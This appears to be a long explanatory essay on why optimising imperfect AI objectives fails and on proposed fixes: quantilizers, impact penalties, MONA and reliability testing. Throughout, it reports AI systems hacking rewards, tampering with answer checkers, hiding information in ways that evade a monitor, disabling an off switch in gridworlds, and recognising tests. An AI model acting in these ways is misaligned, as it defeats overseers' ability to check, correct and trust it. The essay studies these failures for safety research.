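*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers need a limit on how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI. It first disputes the assumption that training produces a system that satisfies its objective. A network of finite size cannot represent every function, finite data differ from the real world, and training stops before it finds the best parameters. A trained system therefore falls short of its objective, which itself falls short of what the developers want.

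Maier and colleagues then rely on theorems by El-Mhamdi and others about the discrepancy between the proxy and the true goal. If very large discrepancies are rarer than very large values of the true goal, optimising the proxy remains useful. As very large discrepancies become relatively more common, optimisation stops helping and then does harm, in some cases without limit. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance which case applies, because nobody can write down the true goal. They consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose systems, because these systems leave so many things unconstrained.

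The example of the trick supports them on one point, which is that ordinary testing can miss the rare answers that strong optimisation can depend on. A developer who inspects 1,000 random answers has a 90% chance of finding no trick, even though tricks decide the outcome more often than not once she chooses among 10,000.

However, developers can sometimes locate the breaking point in advance. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the true score for up to 60,000. Such a forecast requires an independent measure of the truth. Developers can often get one by paying experts to check a sample of outputs during training, and can stop if the results get worse. This fails if quality collapses suddenly or if the experts miss the same flaws as the proxy. The argument of Maier and colleagues is therefore strongest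 for aims that nobody can check, such as good advice about the distant future.

Their mathematical support also has limits, as they partly acknowledge. The theorems cover particular families of distributions and describe what happens as optimisation becomes infinitely strong. Real training applies only finite optimisation, and a bounded error can do only bounded damage to the score. The final step, from a harmful proxy to a loss of human control, also assumes that capable agents will tend to preserve themselves and resist correction, which some philosophers dispute.

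Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the size of the model, but they are vague about where the limit should be. If nobody knows where the breaking point is, they cannot tell whether the margin is wide enough. The argument is directed at general-purpose systems, so it is consistent with much of what Drexler proposed. A discrepancy has fewer ways to grow when the task is narrow and people can measure the result directly.

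### A constraint that training met with a hidden code

Developers who find a gap in an objective can add a requirement to close it, but training may produce a system that meets the requirement in a way they did not intend, which is a form of reward hacking. Maier and colleagues mention the well-known example of an agent in a boat-racing game that circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race. They also cite newer language models that were told to beat a strong chess program and often exploited flaws in the software to register a win.

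Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, describe a subtler case. CycleGAN converts images from one style to another without training on matched pairs of examples. The researchers trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned photographs into maps, and a second turned maps into photographs. The objective penalised maps and photographs that did not look real, but this alone would have allowed the first network to draw a convincing map of somewhere else. CycleGAN therefore also requires a photograph turned into a map and back again to match the original.

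The trained networks met this requirement almost perfectly. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as solid grey, but the second network reproduced every dot in the right place. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's contrast, they found faint variations in areas that had looked empty. The first network had encoded the missing detail in changes too small for a person to notice.

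An image has a lot of room for such a code. A colour image 256 pixels square contains 196,608 brightness values. If each value can rise or fall by one level or stay the same, the changes can in principle carry about 39 kilobytes, enough for a compressed photograph of the same dimensions. But the code was fragile. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 damaged the reconstruction nearly as much as stronger noise did, and saving the map as an ordinary JPEG file destroyed the code.

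The intended solution did not exist, because many different photographs correspond to the same map. Maps do not show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree. Any pair of networks that came close to meeting the requirement had to carry this missing detail somewhere, and the objective did not penalise hiding it in the map. A stricter requirement would only have increased the need for a hidden code.

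Drexler's argument about missing information applies here. The second network received only the map, so the map must have contained the dots that reappeared. An observer can infer this without looking inside either network. Chu and colleagues suggest adding a fourth channel to each map, alongside its three colours, where the networks could store the extra information openly. They also warn developers about any objective that feeds one network's output into another, since training can make the second network unusually sensitive to tiny signals from the first.

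In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the people who built them. They conclude that foundation models have not solved reward hacking and can make it worse. But they also emphasise that the same optimisation produces real discoveries. In its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a brilliant move that broke the conventions of expert play. Dharna and colleagues argue that people can direct this kind of optimisation towards science if they combine well-scoped objectives with rigorous verification and human judgement.

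This advice is sensible, but a collection of surprises cannot show how often surprises happen or how many of them verification would catch. Verification is also much easier in some fields than others. A Go program's move leads to a win or a loss within hours, whereas a flaw in a business plan might take years to appear.

### When a narrow exploit changes unrelated behaviour

A flaw in an objective can also affect how a system behaves on unrelated tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models then began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions that did not involve code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, and it was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the open Qwen models.

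The control experiments are more informative than the main result. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code when the examples presented it as educational. So models could learn to write insecure code with or without the educational framing, but their behaviour elsewhere depended on the apparent reason for writing it.

Later in 2025, Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* similarly reported that models that discovered exploits during reinforcement learning, and learned to cheat on their training tasks, became more misaligned in other tests. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently replicates this in a simple, openly available training environment. Telling a model during training that the exploit is allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduced the effect, as did fixing the training tasks to make the exploit impossible.

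The model still cheats under inoculation prompting. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses an arithmetic game in which a model can either solve the puzzle or tamper with the program that checks its answer. Two small Qwen models exploited this loophole almost every time when the training prompt included an extra line about it. They almost stopped when the researchers removed the line for testing.

An objective can give identical rewards to systems with very different dispositions. Suppose two models both exploit every training task and receive the maximum reward, but one does it only when the prompt permits it and the other does it whenever it can. Stronger optimisation cannot separate them, because the objective does not reward or penalise this difference. A sentence in the prompt can still affect which of the two models training produces.

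Inoculation prompting is not a reliable safeguard yet. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports that the best prompts are hard to choose in advance and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect. The models in *Countdown-Code* also kept the ability to cheat, so a later prompt that resembles the training prompt might make them cheat again. *Shallow Beliefs* also tested whether developers could train the permission in beforehand, by fine-tuning models on synthetic documents designed to implant a protective belief. The models seemed in tests to have adopted the belief, but reward hacking still made them more misaligned.

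### Why does it spread?

One explanation is that the training strengthens a character the model can already imitate, such as a villain. If writing insecure code without a good reason is something a malicious person would do, a small adjustment towards imitating such a person may earn the reward and change many other answers too.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for this character inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into components that are easier to interpret. The component that most strongly pushed the original model towards misalignment also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pre-training text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar components in four open models. Strengthening individual components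 made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models almost restored normal behaviour. The team also searched a million web documents for text that activated these components and found many stories about villains and domination.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes this explanation. Before any harmful training, the researchers measured how closely a model's internal activity on each of 822 test prompts resembled its activity on the harmful training data. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the model's answer became after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Distance made no such difference when the researchers instead prompted a model to act as an evil character. This suggests that harmful training does not simply switch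 the model to a new personality.

They also found that changing the format of the training data, by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by about half on average. In one test, they took the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. This made the second model more misaligned, so there may be no single "misalignment direction" for developers to delete.

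The two explanations are closer than they seem. Distance from the training data predicts where harmful answers will appear, but not why they resemble a villain's answers rather than being merely wrong. The evidence about characters helps explain that resemblance but doesn't predict where the answers will appear. Li and colleagues' results also depend on a language model's harmfulness ratings, which correlated at only 0.60 with human ratings.

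*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces emergent misalignment but finds that the effect depends heavily on minor properties of the training data. A handful of good examples seemed to cure the misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers removed that difference, the quick cure disappeared. Misalignment can clearly spread from a narrow task, but nobody can yet predict reliably how far it will spread in a new model.

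### The case for optimising less

If strong optimisation finds the errors in a proxy, developers might do better to optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a formal case for this. It measures in bits how much information a proxy carries about the true reward. In its model, unless the number of bits is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy will cause a catastrophe and would do better to ignore the proxy. But for any number of bits, some proxy lets a sufficiently limited agent improve on present performance. The paper calls this result Goldilocks' law. The proof establishes that a suitable proxy and level of capability exist, but developers would still have to find them.

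In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a method of optimising less. It needs a base distribution, a way of choosing actions that people already consider acceptable, such as imitating a human professional. The quantilizer ranks the possible actions by the proxy, keeps those in the top fraction q of the base distribution, and chooses among them at random in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 0.01, it behaves like the base distribution on its best-scoring 1% of occasions.

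This gives a guarantee that does not depend on what is wrong with the proxy. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q and reduces the others to zero. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost that is never negative, therefore,

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

If a human professional would take some disastrous action once in a million times and q is 0.01, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 10,000 times. This limit holds even if the proxy gives the action the highest score, in which case a system that maximised the proxy would take it every time.

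Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. The chance that any of n answers is disastrous is at most n times the chance for one. If that chance is one in a million, choosing the best of 100 gives the same limit of one in 10,000, and choosing the best of 60,000 raises the limit to 6%.

A limit on KL divergence alone is much weaker, because it restricts the average change in probability rather than the largest. Raising the chance of the disaster from one in a million to one in ten, while keeping everything else in proportion, produces a KL divergence of about 1.06. The quantilizer has a larger KL divergence of ln(100), or about 4.6, but keeps the chance at or below one in 10,000. Developers who want protection from rare disasters therefore need to know which probabilities a method can increase, and by how much, as well as its KL limit.

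One weakness of the quantilizer's guarantee is that it depends on how safe the base distribution is. If a disaster happens 1% of the time under the base distribution, then with q = 0.01 the bound allows it to happen every time.

Risk also accumulates over repeated decisions. A system that makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, has a 63% chance of at least one disaster. A person facing the same decisions would have a 1% chance. Designers could apply the quantilizer once to a whole plan instead of to each step, but they would then need a base distribution that produces good complete plans reasonably often.

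The method also limits benefits by the same factor as harms. If people would find a brilliant solution only once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds it at most once in 10 million. The method is therefore poorly suited to the kind of discovery that Dharna and colleagues hope for. Developers who face competition may be tempted to keep lowering q.

Optimising less also conflicts with Drexler's argument, which relies on getting close to the best possible score. If removing an idle ability would raise the score by 0.01 and the developer stops 0.05 below the best possible score, the ability can stay. Stopping early protects against errors in the proxy but also weakens the pressure that was supposed to make the system narrow.

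Developers may be able to avoid some of this conflict by optimising strongly for low resource use and more gently for a task score that depends on fallible graders. A computer can count parameters and processing steps exactly, so a system can't earn a better score for using fewer of them without actually doing so. A quantilizer fits this approach because it restricts the choice among a system's outputs but not how small developers can make the system.

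## Can limits on side effects be written into the objective?

Drexler's argument depends on an objective with bounds in space, time and scope, and a penalty for effects outside the task. Developers who want to rely on it have to express the bounds and the penalty in a form that a computer can evaluate, and the penalty is harder to express. A cleaning robot should not break vases, scratch the floor or flood the flat below, and nobody could list everything else it should avoid. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) makes the same point about agents in general. Any action can have many effects, and designers cannot practically penalise every bad one. Researchers have therefore looked for a single measure of impact that would cover effects nobody thought of.

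### A bounded goal and a penalty on impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose an AI that maximises

U = u − μE

where u is its score on the task, E is its impact on the world and μ is the weight on that impact. This is the formula for Drexler's argument without the term for resources. They want u to have an upper bound that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, while E has no bound. If u cannot exceed 1 and μ is 1, no success at the task can make up for an impact greater than 1. An AI that earned a point for every paperclip could make up for any amount of damage by producing enough paperclips.

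Armstrong and Levinstein define an AI's impact by comparison with a world in which nobody ever turned it on. But everything the AI does has some effect. If it makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election, its choice of apricots over biscuits might decide the result. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count this as high impact, because the AI could not have predicted it, so they compare the probabilities of different futures instead of the futures themselves.

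One of their measures describes the world by millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The impact is the most that turning on the AI changes the probability of any combination of values. They hope that an AI could not seize power without disturbing many of these quantities. They acknowledge that an AI already in control of the world could set them all to normal values, so the penalty has to deter it from taking control.

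A low-impact AI might also be useless, since useful work changes the world too. Armstrong and Levinstein illustrate one way around this with the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. Two AIs each calculate one of the two coordinates needed to aim a laser at it, and each considers only the worlds in which the other is switched off. One coordinate is useless without the other, so each AI expects its answer to have little impact, but together the answers allow the asteroid to be deflected. This fails if either AI can detect that the other is running. The paper contains no experiments.

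### The choice of baseline

A penalty on impact needs a baseline, the state of the world against which change is measured. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested three baselines in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds where an agent moves from square to square.

The simplest baseline for measuring side effects is the starting state. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. If the agent leaves the dish alone, the customer eats the sushi, and the agent is penalised because the world now differs from its starting state. With this baseline, the agent learned to take the sushi off the belt under two of the three penalties the team tried.

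The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. With this baseline, the agent is no longer penalised for the eaten sushi. But in another gridworld, it earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of a belt. It would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalised for as long as the vase stays intact. Agents learned to lift the vase off the belt, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break.

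*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if it had done nothing on that step alone. The agent is penalised for each change only once, when it makes the change. After it takes a vase off a conveyor belt, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent incurs no further penalty and has no reason to put the vase back.

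This baseline alone misses delayed effects. Putting a vase on a conveyor belt breaks nothing at first, and by the time the vase falls, doing nothing for one step would not save it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate the future with and without each action and compare the results. The simulation has to be accurate, and theirs was perfect because the gridworlds were simple.

"Doing nothing" can also be a bad baseline. Krakovna and her co-authors give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. An agent judged against that crash gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is hard to define one like it for every task.

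### Measuring the difference

The designer must also decide how to measure the distance from the baseline. One option is to check whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. This fails when the task requires something irreversible, because the agent then receives the maximum penalty whatever else it does, and the penalty is the same whether it breaks one vase or a hundred.

Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, measures how much of the world the agent has put out of its own reach:

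d = (1/N) Σ max(Rₓ(baseline) − Rₓ(now), 0)

The sum covers all N possible states, and Rₓ measures how easily the agent can reach state x. In the simplest version, Rₓ is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. If pushing a box into a corner makes 30 of 100 states unreachable, the penalty is 0.3, while pushing it somewhere that leaves more states reachable might give a penalty of 0.05. In a gridworld with such a box, agents with this penalty took a longer route to keep the box out of the corner.

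Attainable utility preservation, the method in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, and the agent pays for changing its own ability to achieve them. In the version that Turner later used for larger worlds, the agent's reward for taking action a in state s is

r(s, a) − (μ/N) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here r is the ordinary reward, N is the number of auxiliary goals and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then did its best at that goal.

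Suppose a shortcut scores 1 and a detour scores 0.8, and the agent's ability to achieve its one auxiliary goal is 0.9 if it does nothing. The detour leaves this ability unchanged, but the shortcut cuts it to 0.1. After the penalty, the shortcut is worth 1 − 0.8μ and the detour 0.8, so the agent takes the detour when μ is greater than 0.25. The original version of the method also divides the penalty by the agent's total ability when it does nothing, here 0.9, which lowers the threshold to 0.225.

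The auxiliary goals don't need to include anything people care about. Turner and his co-authors chose theirs at random, reasoning that spilled paint or broken equipment interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designers should have specified. In their gridworlds, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effects.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. This matters if the agent has an off switch, because disabling it lets the agent achieve more later. In one test, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents that were penalised for any change and could simulate the consequences several steps ahead left it alone. A simpler version without the simulation failed this test. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also discourages an agent from improving things.

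### Results in larger worlds

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so one disturbance can spread unpredictably. The agent earns rewards for tasks such as building grey patterns or removing red ones. The levels also contain green patterns that don't affect the reward, and damage to these counts as the side effect.

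In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained agents in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. A small network compressed each view of the game into one number, which they used as the reward for that goal. The table compares their agents with agents trained by a standard algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns | 28% | higher |
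| Building among more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Building while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Removing patterns | about 75% | about the same |

These were good results for 2020, and surprisingly, the penalty sometimes raised the reward. But the researchers tested the agents on the same levels used for training. A cruder penalty on any change from the starting state protected the green patterns better in some static levels, though agents trained with it earned less reward. Where new cells appeared at random, these agents wandered and usually earned nothing, which fits the problem with the starting-state baseline.

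Later work has been scattered. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used SafeLife's damage signal to train a separate safety agent, and what it learned could transfer to other tasks. In *Low-impact agency* (2023), Naiff and Goel reviewed the field and called a formal definition of low impact "elusive". *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still used the stepwise inaction baseline.

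*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests the idea on agents built from language models. The agents ask one another for favours, some of which are traps that can harm an absent team. Penalising that harm cut its rate among the trap favours by nearly half, from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favours that the agents granted by about a tenth, from 77.5% to 70.5%. The penalty targeted a harm that the researchers had already identified, so the experiment doesn't test whether a general measure of impact would have caught it.

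### How impact penalties can fail

The stepwise baseline stops the agent from undoing its own good work, at least in the tests. But sometimes an agent should undo what it did. If it opens a gate to get through, people usually want it to close the gate afterwards. A stepwise baseline penalises the agent for opening the gate and can penalise it again for closing it, because the gate would now stay open if the agent did nothing.

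Attainable utility preservation has another gap, because it measures only what the agent itself could achieve. The agent might build a helper that does the task destructively but stops whenever the agent turns to one of the auxiliary goals. Immediately after building it, the agent can achieve every auxiliary goal as well as before, so the basic formula gives almost no penalty. Once the helper is at work, its damage happens whether or not the agent acts, so the agent isn't penalised for that either. Simulating the future after each action helps, since the damage then counts against the decision to build the helper, but only if the simulation runs far enough ahead and predicts the helper's behaviour correctly.

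Armstrong and Levinstein warn of a similar problem with several separate AIs, whose decisions may add up to a large impact even if each decision has a small one. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and output of the others, but they call this a patch. People stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which may happen before the idea is safe.

Choosing the weight μ is also difficult. Turner and his co-authors suggest starting with a high weight, at which the agent does nothing, and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had considered this approach and warned that a designer might lower the weight a million times with no effect, then find that the next reduction takes the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. They add that some tasks may have no safe weight.

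A change to the shortcut example shows how this could happen. Suppose there are ten auxiliary goals, each with a value of 0.9, and the shortcut damages only one of them. The average penalty is a tenth of what it was, so with the original version of the method, the weight must exceed 2.25 before the agent takes the detour. But in the gridworlds of *Conservative Agency*, the agent never finished its task if the weight was above 1. Finishing ended the episode, which reduced the agent's ability at every auxiliary goal to zero. If the shortcut and the detour both ended the episode this way, no weight would make the agent take the detour and finish.

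*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the weight while the system is in use. The weight rises after each bad outcome and falls after good ones, which keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes close to a target people choose. This seems well suited to small, frequent harms that someone notices quickly. It offers much less protection against a disaster that happens once, because the weight rises only afterwards.

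### Looking one step ahead

Drexler's condition that objectives be bounded in time is easier to implement, because developers decide how far ahead the training algorithm counts rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prevent multi-step reward hacking. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action if it leads to more reward at any later point. Training can therefore find a plan whose early steps look pointless, whether or not anybody understands the plan.

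MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It strengthens an action only according to

reward for this step + approval for this step

where approval is an overseer's judgement, before seeing any results, of how useful the action will be later on. The agent can still learn long plans, but the foresight in them comes from the overseer.

One of the three test environments is a gridworld in which the agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both boxes and score twice. Ordinary training finds this trick because the extra point far outweighs the penalty for the extra steps. Under MONA, blocking the camera loses 0.01 and earns no approval, so training doesn't favour it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026)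 confirmed from the original team's published data that, in a neural-network version of the test, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA.

In the other two environments, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did two-step tasks. In one, it wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its code then did badly on better tests the researchers had kept back. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests and higher on the researchers' tests.

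In the third environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the rewritten applications satisfied the monitor but conveyed nationality through their tone. The model described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion. Its decisions were better than was possible without knowing the nationality. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without knowing the nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference.

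CycleGAN similarly hid details in its maps because training rewarded one network for what a second could do with its output. MONA removes that reward, so the first step gets no reward for passing on hidden information. The overseer does not have to find the hidden code or even suspect that one exists.

This protection disappears if approval depends on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how well a fixed copy of the model decided the loan, the applications began to convey nationality again. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge. MONA also removes only the incentive that training provides, so a model that acquired a tendency to cheat from another source might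 still cheat.

MONA also prevents the agent from learning good plans that the overseer fails to appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues think that AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol would have been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to learn with MONA. They intend the method for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and do not recommend it for current systems, whose failures people can mostly still detect.

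Good approval may also be hard to produce. The gridworld experiment used approval calculated from a policy that already behaved as intended, which no developer would have for a new task. Heath replaced it with approval that a model had learned from examples. His best agent never cheated either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the original approval. The low figure may mostly reflect too little training, because he trained the agent for 1,536 steps and the original experiments used about a million.

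### Agents that receive their limits as instructions

Most AI agents today are language models that use software tools, and users set a task's scope largely by describing it in words. Developers can also limit what the agent can do with permissions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions Progent, a system that gives each use of a tool only the access it needs. The paper also describes a common standard for connecting models to tools, which lets a provider label a tool as read-only or destructive but treats the labels as advice. A permission enforced by software is a constraint that holds however much the agent would gain by breaking it, whereas an instruction works only to the extent that training has made the model follow instructions.

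Recent evidence suggests that writing limits on side effects into the objective is not yet reliable. Without a penalty, the agents in *The Helpful Agent Problem* granted more than three-quarters of the favours, bypassing the intended workflow. More than two-fifths of the trap favours harmed the absent team.

Developers can also put such limits into training. *RLVP* (2026) rewards agents for completing a task and separately penalises them for breaking explicit rules, such as a requirement to check a file before changing it. Agents trained only on outcomes learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules, because breaking them did not affect the result. The penalty brought violations close to zero on controlled administrative and customer-service tasks, and the success rate stayed high. This strongly supports penalising off-task behaviour when a program can check for it.

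*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes side effects easier to check by narrowing the definition. It counts a change only if the change affects a designated part of the world, such as a bank ledger, a database or a message to somebody else. The change must also be one that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing, and that the agent cannot quickly and cheaply reverse. Software can monitor a list of designated parts, but the developer must again specify in advance what matters, and the penalty does not cover damage to anything left off the list.

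## How can one tell that an opaque system meets its specification?

A limit on side effects, like any other part of a specification, constrains a finished system only as far as people know the system meets it. They cannot check an opaque system by studying how it works. They can test it, prove that its responses satisfy a condition over a range of inputs, or require it to supply a proof with each answer. Testing works on almost any system but cannot establish very low failure rates. Proof can cover every case, but someone must first state the requirement mathematically.

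### What a perfect test record establishes

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use, and testers try it on n inputs drawn at random from the same source. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

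p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, statisticians say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would produce a perfect record less than 5% of the time. After 1,000 tests without a failure, for example, the limit is 0.3%.

Drug regulators use the same rule. If 1,500 patients take a new drug and none has a stroke, the upper limit on the risk of a stroke is 1 in 500. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Likewise, a system with a perfect record may be far more reliable than the limit suggests, but nobody can tell this from the record alone.

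Some systems need to be much more reliable than any drug trial could establish. A commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider this reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But under the 3/n rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years with a single unit, to show that one system meets the requirement.

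In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli analysed a requirement ten times as strict, which allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. A system that only just met it would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running side by side, testers would wait about 114 years for the first failure.

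The number of tests matters more than the number of hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from 1.14 million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second to about 16 months for one that handles one input a day. The developers of a language model could probably generate three billion answers too, but somebody has to judge whether each answer is right. At a minute each, judging them would take about 5,700 years of uninterrupted work, and an automatic judge makes errors of its own.

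### What people believed before the tests

Littlewood and Strigini also ask how confident an observer should be after watching a system run for t₀ hours without a failure. For someone who knows nothing else about it, they put the chance of another t failure-free hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of running for another 1,000, a 10% chance of running for another 9,000, and about a 0.1% chance of running for another million. Someone who already had good reasons to trust the system could be more optimistic. But an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours can conclude that the system has an even chance of running for another million only if they were almost that confident before testing began.

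In most engineering, that earlier confidence comes largely from understanding. Designers rely on well-tested theory, change a trusted design only a little at a time, and make parts strong enough for worse conditions than they expect. People who do not understand a system have fewer such reasons for confidence, but they can still look at the record of the method that produced it. If all ten earlier systems built by the same method met their requirements, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will, which is far below the confidence an airliner needs. Drexler's argument might also raise someone's confidence that a system lacks an off-task ability, but nobody has measured the strength of the tendency he describes.

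Fixing each fault when it causes a failure does not solve the problem either, because the faults that remain are the ones that rarely cause failures. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In a study of some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired version has to be rebuilt. Retraining a neural network may be riskier still, since it can change many parameters at once.

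Another idea is to build three versions of a system and use the answer that at least two of them give. If each version failed on one input in a million, and the failures were independent, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. Neural networks trained on similar data seem likely to share difficult inputs too. Testers could measure how often the versions fail together, but showing that this happens less than once in a billion hours would again take billions of hours.

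### When tests differ from use

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the conditions the system will be used in. Thompson's circuit passed its tests and then became unreliable when he opened the laboratory windows. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a failure rate measured in one setting into a rate for another.

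Testers can often infer how a physical structure will behave under one condition from how it behaved under another. A bridge that holds a 40-tonne lorry will hold a 20-tonne one, and the guaranteed margins of a linear-quadratic regulator cover a range of errors in the plant model. Testers usually cannot do this with software, because a specific combination of events can cause a failure even if the software handled every more demanding combination they tried.

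Language models add a further difficulty because they can often recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The closed models came from three companies, and the newest model from each scored highest in its family. Needham and colleagues had reported scores of up to 0.83 on an earlier collection of records in 2025.

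A model that can recognise tests may or may not behave differently in them. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal activity associated with recognising a test changed the models' safety-related behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model remarked too often that it was probably being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind tighten the limit only on its failure rate in tests.

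### Proving where a collision warning is safe

A proof can cover infinitely many situations, including those no tester thought to try. Aircraft collision avoidance is a good example because optimisation produced the system and engineers can state precisely what it should prevent.

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace an earlier system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes how it works. ACAS X is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It gives pilots instructions about vertical speed, such as "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", and can also report that no action is necessary.

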